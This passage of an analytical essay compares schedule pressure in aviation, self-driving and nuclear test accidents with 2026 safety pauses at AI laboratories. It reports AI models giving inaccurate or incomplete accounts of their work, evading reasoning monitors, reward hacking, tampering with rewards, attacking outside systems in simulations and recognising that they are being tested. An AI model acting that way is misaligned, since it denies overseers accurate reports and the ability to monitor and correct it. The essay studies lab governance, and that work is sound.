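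OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The company had planned to release the model within days or weeks, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account.

The company still had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more would follow soon.

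### The replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. For customers, the cancellation meant a delay of a few weeks.

It is unclear how fully OpenAI had solved the problems. OpenAI's safety report on the new models, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says they behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of its work, so the models that replaced it had a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in the new models, since OpenAI compared them with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the cancelled model.

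GPT-6.2 Astra also evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. OpenAI had relied on that kind of monitoring to justify releasing a Critical model in September. It classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical too, and the model was the first it had released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Basis OpenAI gave | Length of the hold |
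|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause Astra work below the new security requirements | Critical level not ruled out | 27 days to the rollout, though some work continued |
| 18 August (announced) | Disclose a pause in some RL training and keep the largest run on hold | The Hugging Face breach and early results for Astra | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | New security requirements in place | – |
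| 1 to 3 September | Place Astra at Critical and release it with restrictions | Safeguards judged sufficient | – |
| About 20 September | Stop training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A new incident | 11 days |
| 28 September | Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in alignment tests | 50 days to GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Deadlines and rivals

OpenAI mentioned no launch date, funding round or rival in its August and early September statements, but it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That meets the first part of the standard of evidence. Nothing published shows that OpenAI shortened a hold or brought forward the 28 August restart because of this cost.

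In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They were arguing for shared standards, so they had a reason to stress the competitive disadvantage, but they were also admitting that they thought about competition when they decided about safety.

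GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a documented launch date, but OpenAI scrapped the release. The commercial pressures around its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, are easier to identify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model came out just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year. It advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI therefore had reasons to want a mid-November release, but the timing alone does not show that it released GPT-6.2 Astra before the model was ready.

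California made a much stronger accusation in a lawsuit filed in November, alleging that OpenAI's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This is so far only one side's claim, but if the case produces internal emails or testimony, they could provide the missing evidence of whether deadlines affected the company's decisions.

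### Anthropic: a weaker pledge and several holds

In February 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

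This is the clearest example of competition affecting a laboratory's rules on when to stop. The new policy made the pledge weakest when competitors were closest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Like Gulfstream's change to the stick shaker, it weakened a limit in advance. The change can be defended, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several interruptions to the company's work that year. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to reward-hack, or find ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze for about a month all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security,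 reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* adds that Anthropic announced around the same time that it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused training in its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, though some high-risk environments still awaited a manual review.

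The April freeze is the best evidence that speed weakened a safety check at an AI laboratory in 2026. Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing RL environments "faster than our systems could vet them". During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for various faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated system's warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

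Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, but the company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents.

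Under the three-part standard, this case lacks a deadline. The weakened check is well documented, and Anthropic itself connects it with the pace of work. The company does not say why it was producing environments so quickly, though competition is an obvious possibility.

Anthropic conceded in September that its pre-release audits, too, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for the behaviour.

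In the autumn Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that no incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Meta's delay

In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported the remark in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so it was useful to his argument. His remark alone cannot establish what rule applied, what evidence triggered the delay or how much Meta lost by it, so the case adds little to the evidence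 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two readings of the holds

On a favourable reading, laboratories will accept delay when they find something wrong. The best evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withdrew because of its own test results, without waiting for an accident, even though it had a launch planned within weeks and a conference the next day. Anthropic's February rollback, April freeze and six-week delay also came before an incident or independently of one. Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive, since it was under heavy public scrutiny and the cancellation made it look responsible. But most companies that act on safety may have other motives too, and the model stayed off the market regardless.

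On the less favourable reading, the laboratories stopped when events forced them to and restarted as soon as they could. OpenAI's two broad training pauses, of 14 and 11 days, both followed incidents, as did Anthropic's summer pauses. In each case the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

A pause should last as long as it takes to find and correct the fault, which a software company can sometimes do in days, so the short pauses are not strong evidence by themselves. OpenAI's second failure, about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, is more troubling because it suggests that the first pause ended too soon. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it then cut its training systems off from the internet. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document the safety of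 such runs before continuing them.

Both readings are consistent with a willingness to lose several weeks. The record does not yet show whether a laboratory would hold back a leading model indefinitely if it had no replacement nearly ready and a rival was about to overtake it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that had proved harder to control in internal tests. Employees were discussing options that included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation, and OpenAI had begun releasing another version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before.

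## What the accidents share and where they differ

The evidence for schedule pressure is much stronger in some of the four accidents than in others. The table lists them from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Accident | Deadline on record | Kind of departure | Earlier warning | Who could stop the test | Official view of schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulfstream G650, 2011 | Certification by 28 September 2011 | All four kinds, from skipping a step to explaining away a surprise | Two uncommanded rolls | The crew; nobody in the telemetry trailer had the job | It "likely contributed" to the main errors |
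| Uber test car, 2018 | Driverless service by the end of 2018, according to journalists | Weaker checks, adopted before the test | 37 crashes and incidents; 18 operators using phones | The operator, alone in the car | Not discussed |
| Airbus A330, 1994 | Late certification, with customers waiting | Wrong thrust setting and incomplete briefing | None clear: earlier runs went well | The captain, who was also carrying out the test | Not listed as a cause, but the captain's busy day affected the briefing |
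| Chernobyl, 1986 | A maintenance shutdown, but no fixed date | Change of plan during the test | Low reactivity margin; collapse in power | The operating staff | Emphasis on design, communication and unclear responsibilities |

The evidence of schedule pressure is strongest for the G650, because the NTSB named particular errors to which the pressure had probably contributed. Uber is second because its wish to test faster is documented, although no official body examined its deadlines. The A330 is third because its captain had a crowded day. Chernobyl is a close fourth, since the case for haste there rests mainly on the order of events, a long delay followed by a test at the wrong power.

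In each accident, the people best placed to stop the test were also responsible for carrying it out, and this common factor is better documented than a deadline. The A330's captain was switching off hydraulics when he needed to be watching the speed, and Uber had its operators record events as well as watch the road.

### How departures arise

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after years of damage to the O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how the agency accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged seals became routine. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

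It worked through official procedures. Engineers reported a sign of danger, NASA acknowledged it, reviewers examined the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, the damage accepted last time became the standard, so the limit moved a little each time. NASA's repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan thought the search for rule-breakers after the disaster had drawn attention away from this process. In her 1996 book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers had together formed a view of the situation that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong".

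Gulfstream's raising of the G650's stick-shaker threshold partly fits this description. But Gulfstream raised it once, 26 days before the crash, while NASA had accepted damaged seals over several years, so the change is at most the first round of Vaughan's process. The missed takeoff speeds fit less well, because the team never accepted them and was still trying to correct them on the last run.

Normalisation can also happen without a deadline influencing each decision. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan had found that production pressure directly affected the Challenger decision. When she testified about Columbia that April, she had seen no evidence of a similar direct effect, although the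 normalisation was even more entrenched. Her judgement was provisional because the investigation was still under way.

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was more interested in how cost and effort influence work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the work becomes uneconomic, too demanding or unsafe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers find ways to save effort, and together these pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

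Overlapping safeguards can hide this movement. If one safeguard fails while the others hold, nothing visible happens, so nobody has an obvious reason to restore it. Whether one person's short cut is safe then depends on what people in other departments have done. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, after decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and harbour procedures had each reduced the margin of safety.

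Uber's removal of the second operator fits Rasmussen's model well. The company could immediately run more cars with the same staff. The loss of safety was invisible as long as the remaining operator watched the road, and it might have been tolerable if Uber had not also weakened the car's automatic braking. But the model does not show that a deadline mattered, since a company with no launch date would also like to halve the number of people in each car.

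Rasmussen attributes several accidents, including Chernobyl, to pressure for cost-effectiveness "in an aggressive, competitive environment". This is an odd description of a Soviet state power station. His remedy fits Chernobyl better. He wanted organisations to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. According to the IAEA group, the equipment that calculated Unit 4's reactivity margin was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

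The design documents were also wrong about the void coefficient, which describes how a reactor's reactivity changes as its cooling water turns to steam. If it is positive, more steam raises the power, which makes more steam. The documents gave a negative coefficient for normal operation, but at the time of the accident it was positive. The operators therefore could not tell how close they were to the limit of safe operation, which the documents had put in the wrong place.

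Rasmussen also argues that if people had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another would very likely have set it off later. That may be true of an organisation whose safeguards have decayed, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened.

Aviation researchers have studied a much faster process. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* (2026) defines it as an unconscious tendency to stay with the original plan although conditions have changed. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998), an early account from NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from 37 accidents in which the NTSB had found crew behaviour to be a cause. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. A common pattern was that the crew carried on as planned when another course might have been wiser, for example by landing when they could have climbed away and tried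 again.

Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons for this. The signs of trouble may be ambiguous, especially when conditions worsen gradually. Crews may underestimate the risk because the same action has worked before. Safety may conflict with another goal, such as arriving on time or not losing face in front of other pilots. Stress and lack of time can stop people from thinking through what will happen next. They also suggest that pilots may see turning back as a loss, since people in experiments took more risks when trying to avoid a loss.

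The decision to run the Chernobyl test at 200 MW(th) has several of these features. The staff had no current figure for the reactivity margin, did not understand how the shutdown rods could behave, and had spent almost an hour getting the reactor ready. But they deliberately gave up part of the plan to keep its goal, so "unconscious" does not describe the decision well.

None of the three explanations fits the A330 crash closely. The crew had not spent months accepting a known fault, and the conditions before takeoff gave no obvious sign that the plan had failed. Orasanu and Martin's point about past success comes closest, because the same test had gone well that afternoon.

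All three processes can occur without a deadline. Time pressure could strengthen any of them, but finding one in an accident report is not evidence that people were in a hurry.

### A study of deadlines and safety

To find out whether deadlines make safety decisions worse, researchers need to compare decisions made under time pressure with similar ones made without it. They can rarely do this with accident reports, but they can with drug approvals, because regulators approve many drugs and then collect reports of their side effects.

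Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 approved drug applications in the United States and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. Across the main regulators in their data, 18.64 per cent of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. No formal rule required this, since regulators had a fixed number of days for each application regardless of the time of year. The researchers think that officials were trying to finish pending work before the month or year ended.

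They then compared the side effects reported for drugs approved in December and at other times, allowing for the disease and the year of approval. The December drugs had about 20 per cent more reports. The estimate was similar in the US and the EU, but statistically stronger in the EU than in the US, where it was only just distinguishable from chance. The difference was larger in years when regulators had left more approvals until December, as one would expect if workload mattered.

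Cohen and colleagues examined whether December's drugs were more dangerous to begin with. They found that these drugs were no more novel than others, and that the difference remained after allowing for the size of the US market. They also checked whether companies had timed risky applications to reach an overworked regulator. For US drugs with known application dates, they calculated when each decision was due. Drugs due in December did not have more reported side effects, so the problem seems connected with when regulators actually made the decision.

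The study has important limits. A report of a side effect does not prove that the drug caused it, and the researchers inferred haste from the calendar without observing anyone at work. They could not see when regulators rejected drugs. They also could not measure how much patients gained from the approved drugs, so they do not claim that slower reviews would be better overall. Evidence on formal deadlines is disputed. A 2008 study led by Daniel Carpenter found more safety problems among drugs approved just before official US deadlines, but Cohen and colleagues cite two later papers that question how robust this result was.

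Reviewing a drug application is very different from flying a test aircraft, but the study is useful here because it includes hurried decisions that turned out well and still finds a difference.

### When going ahead pays

Going ahead with a test under time pressure is not always a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would cost $10 million and remove all risk of a $1 billion accident. The expected loss from going ahead is the probability of an accident multiplied by $1 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay only if that probability is below 1 per cent.

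| Risk of an accident | Expected loss from going ahead | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, as the team believes | $3 million | $10 million | Go ahead |
| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | Neither |
| 3%, the true risk | $30 million | $10 million | Delay |

A team that believes the risk is 0.3 per cent goes ahead with the test, expecting to be $7 million better off than if it waited. If the true risk is 3 per cent, going ahead costs $20 million more than the delay on average. The team has weighed the costs correctly but has the wrong probability. Even so, 97 out of 100 such tests will end safely.

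A deadline can affect this decision by making delay more expensive. If missing the date raised the cost of delay to $40 million, the break-even risk would be 4 per cent, and a team that knew the true risk would still go ahead. A deadline can also make people reluctant to ask questions that might raise their estimate of the risk. The NTSB thought something like this had happened at Gulfstream. A later deadline would reduce the cost of delay, but it would correct a wrong estimate only if someone used the time to check it.

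The break-even risk also depends on who bears the cost of an accident. If the company would bear only $200 million and other people the rest, its own break-even risk is 5 per cent. People outside the company, like the pedestrian killed in Tempe, can bear the risk without having a say in it.

The team can have good reason to stop before it is sure that its estimate is wrong. Suppose it thinks the risk is either 0.3 or 3 per cent. If it gives the higher figure more than about a 26 per cent chance of being right, the average risk is above the break-even point. Delaying then has a lower expected loss than going ahead, even if the team still thinks the lower figure is more likely.

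A quick check can be worthwhile even when the team has much less doubt. If the team gives the higher figure only a 10 per cent chance, its expected loss from going ahead is $5.7 million, which is too low to justify the cost of a full delay. If a $1 million check would show which figure is right, the team could go ahead at a risk of 0.3 per cent and delay at 3 per cent, for a total expected cost of $4.7 million, including the check. The check saves $1 million on average, although nine times out of ten it only confirms what the team already thought. The analysis of takeoff speeds that Gulfstream did not perform was a check of this kind.

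### Why safe runs reassure too much

Teams often estimate risk from what has happened so far, though a safe run is usually only weak evidence of safety. Vaughan reports that at a board hearing on the Columbia accident, the aeronautics professor Sheila Widnall described how, at NASA, "every flight becomes data that says it's safe to fly".

If each run has a 5 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of eleven safe runs in a row is 0.95 to the power of 11, or 57 per cent. A team facing five times the break-even risk in the example would therefore probably complete eleven runs without an accident. Even at a 10 per cent risk per run, the chance would be 31 per cent.

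Eleven safe runs show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the risk of an accident is below about 24 per cent per run. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 299 runs without an accident. Uber's operator had driven the Tempe route 73 times in self-driving mode, and by the same standard 73 safe trips are consistent with a risk of 4 per cent per trip.

The runs should not change the decision in the earlier example much either. A team that gave the 3 per cent figure a 26 per cent chance of being right should still give it about 21 per cent after eleven safe runs.

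The calculation gives the G650's eleven completed takeoffs too much weight because it assumes that every run carries the same risk. The captain was raising the nose more aggressively as the morning went on, so the early takeoffs were weak evidence of how dangerous the last would be.

Counting only crashes also wastes information. All eleven G650 takeoffs were safe, but they all missed the target speed. A team that recorded them as failed predictions would have had good reason to stop, even without crash statistics.

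### The rushed tests that ended safely

The four tests are known because they ended in accidents, and this limits what they can show about deadlines. Hardly anyone investigates a hurried test that goes well. Suppose there are 1,000 test programmes, 600 of them rushed, and each has a 1 per cent chance of an accident whether it is rushed or not. On average there will be ten accidents, six in rushed programmes. Someone who studied only the accidents would see that most happened in rushed programmes and might easily blame the rush, though it had made no difference.

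If only 300 of the 1,000 programmes were rushed, the same six accidents would mean an accident rate of 2 per cent for rushed programmes, compared with about 0.6 per cent for the others, and deadlines would look dangerous. The accident reports could be identical in both situations, so we also need to know how many of the programmes without a report were rushed.

The same problem applies to broken rules. Rasmussen argues that people practically never follow work instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike just by following theirs exactly. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following normal practice. To show that breaking the rule was dangerous, an investigator would have to know how often people broke it without harm.

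Investigators also know the outcome of the decisions they review. Orasanu and Martin warn against judging a decision by its result, since one aircraft may land safely through a sudden change of wind and the next may not. They acknowledge that their own list of errors has this weakness because it comes from accident reports. Plan continuation bias was one of the most common themes in a study of 19 airline accidents. A Flight Safety Foundation article on the study suggests that other crews, knowing only what the accident crews knew at each moment, would be vulnerable to similar mistakes.

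Chernobyl shows how much this can distort an official account. The Soviet experts who came to Vienna in 1986 blamed the accident on an unlikely combination of violations by the staff. The IAEA group admitted that it had found this explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. It later withdrew some of its criticisms of the operators.

The objection is strong, so these four cases cannot show how much deadlines raise the risk of an accident. The objection is weaker against claims about what happened in a particular case. Uber's reason for using one operator does not depend on how other companies behaved, and the FAA's letters about Gulfstream's schedule predate the crash. Investigators can overlook schedule pressure as well as exaggerate it.

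Researchers have found partial ways round the problem. Orasanu and Martin propose looking for the same signals and decisions in reports of incidents that did not become accidents, though people report only what they notice and are willing to describe. Records of ordinary operations do not have this limitation. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) covered both aircraft that flew into storms near airports and aircraft that went round them. Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) argued that research on how storms affect air traffic had still not paid enough attention to differences in pilot behaviour.

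According to Vaughan, the Columbia investigators made a comparison within NASA by examining other technical problems from the same period for which the agency, working under the same conditions, had halted launches to make repairs. Gulfstream's files might allow a similar comparison, since the company convened a safety review board for the yaw damper fault but not for the rolls.

To make the missing comparison for test programmes in general, researchers would need a record of every go/no-go decision, including those that ended safely. Someone would have to note, at the time of each decision, how many days remained before the deadline, what the protocol required, what the team had changed and whether the last result had been a surprise. Researchers could then see whether teams depart from the protocol more often as the deadline approaches.

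Counting departures from protocol and unexpected events would work better than counting accidents, which are too rare. A study would need about 2,300 rushed tests and 2,300 unhurried ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the accident rate from 1 to 2 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. It would need only about 200 of each to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of tests with departures.

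Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell how much danger haste added. Technical problems often put programmes behind schedule, as problems with the G650's systems did, and those problems may themselves make a test more dangerous. The most informative deadlines would be those set independently of the machine's condition, such as the end of a financial year or a conference booked long in advance.

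## Rules that protect a decision to stop, and how far AI laboratories have them

The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure had probably contributed to the G650 crash, but it recommended stronger procedures, and none of its ten recommendations was to set a later deadline. This fits its view that good procedures can offset a tight schedule. The IAEA group similarly said of Chernobyl that a test should stop when its procedure breaks down, and not resume until people have properly evaluated any changes.

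### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB asked Gulfstream to commission an audit of its safety management before starting its next major certification programme, and to share what it had learned with other manufacturers and flight-test groups. Howard and Donovan's presentation is one example of this sharing. The other eight recommendations went to the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee, an independent organisation. Most called for written guidance on running test flights and managing their risks. A Gulfstream vice president had blamed a lack of guidance for the company's failure to extend its safety management system to flight testing.

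Gulfstream responded to the crash by bringing safety management into its flight tests. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and it mainly asked the FAA to issue guidance, so a manufacturer that disliked the advice could probably have ignored it.

An investigation protects later tests only if the people running them use its findings. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers modified the control rods in reactors of the same type and changed how operators ran them. The head of the IAEA thought the wider faults, including unclear responsibilities and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, would need sustained work at national level. He noted that the USSR had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

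These investigations and the older military rules suggest five safeguards for a decision to stop. AI laboratories have adopted parts of them, but the company usually keeps the final decision.

### Limits fixed before the test

A minimum speed for the A330 test would have been one such limit, and OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are others. But OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises rigorous checks first, but it could still loosen the limit when competition is strongest, and Anthropic could do the same with its weakened pledge to pause.

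OpenAI's September proposal would require documents before a frontier RL run continues, and ideally these would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such cases are a goal rather than current practice at OpenAI, which called them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's guidelines also leave out deployment inside and outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

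One of the guidelines would limit how unreliable the tests can be. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress above a certain level. This is a good idea, but its value depends on where that level is set. Apollo found suspicions of testing in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting, so a limit of 40 per cent would have blocked the model but a limit of 60 per cent would not.

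American state laws mostly leave stopping rules to the companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's amended RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but this threshold does not determine when a developer must stop. The act requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at release. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company with a weak stopping rule could apparently comply with the law as long as it followed that rule.

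The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring a stop. One framework apparently written to meet it, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on METR's website, allows development, release or use to proceed only when the risk is acceptable. It also adds safety margins where the risk is uncertain. But independent assessment only "may inform decisions", so the company presumably judges for itself what is acceptable.

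OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act, has a different gap. It applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, before any release.

### A mandatory hold after a surprise

OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. A run could therefore continue for an hour after that without anyone breaking the rule. The September guidelines would improve on this with a priority alert that pauses the run automatically.

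Deciding which events should trigger a hold is harder. Gulfstream may have taken the G650's two rolls less seriously because the pilots recovered without damage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raises a similar concern about OpenAI's guidelines. He wants an attempt by a model to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems right, because the attempt is evidence about the model, and the safeguard may fail next time.

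OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of a useful hold. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account.

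Government rules on this point are weaker. In the autumn of 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. The US Navy's rule is stricter because it keeps a test on hold until someone has explained the result, whereas a laboratory can contain a model without knowing why it misbehaved.

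Illinois's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. A report would not in itself stop the work.

### Approval from outside the schedule

The Chernobyl staff changed the test's power level without asking anyone outside the plant. At 200 MW(th), the reactor was at about 6 per cent of full power. According to the IAEA group, control below 10 per cent relied on detectors outside the core, which could not show how power was distributed inside it. The operators also had little or no experience of controlling a reactor with so much xenon at low power. A reviewer who knew the design might well have raised both problems, even without knowing about the fault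 in the shutdown rods.

OpenAI's September guidelines provide for dissent before a training run and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Three approvals are harder to get than one, but all three people work for the company and two lead research. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management would not hold all the vetoes.

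OpenAI has also moved its safety teams closer to the people who set its release schedule. In July 2026 it placed them under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the change partly by saying that "release cycles have come down greatly".

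There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Chen said it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, which could help avoid a repeat of GPT-4o, when testers had only a week at the end. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the change, but that does not show what would happen if the head of safety wanted to stop a model and the head of research did not. The US Air Force Test Center avoids that question by requiring reviewers who have no stake in the test's success.

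A court could in theory require outside approval. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit and reported that others doubted it on free-speech grounds.

### Authority to stop without penalty

Uber's later rule let any employee in its self-driving division ask for testing to stop. OpenAI's rule does not go as far. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can flag a model's misbehaviour for investigation and ask the company to disclose it, though technical staff decide whether to disclose it. The rule does not mention a right to halt a run. An automatic pause partly avoids the need for such protection, because nobody has to risk their job by calling for it.

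It is disputed whether OpenAI penalizes employees for speaking up. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They believe they were dismissed for safety advocacy, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and referred to a further breach of trust, which it did not describe.

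Neither side has published enough for outsiders to resolve the dispute, and nobody claims that the three were dismissed for stopping a test. But the alleged misconduct included sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and other employees may become more cautious about doing that, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

Illinois's law protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential channels for reporting them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This should make reporting safer, but an employee who reports a dangerous run still has to wait for someone else to stop it.

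David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued when he resigned that public debate should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and consider culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him and agrees that rules alone will fail if people are determined to get round them. The G650 crew carried on after reaching its 11-degree limit, which partly supports this view. But the limit was badly defined and nobody on the ground had the job of enforcing it, so better rules might have helped too.

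### Outside investigation

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to work inside the company. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length of first phase | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may request redactions |
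| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms are good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside testers and that payment never depended on the results.

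The agreements still fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and face limits on whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an investigator would most need to know about a rushed release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to such a check by including how test results inform release decisions.

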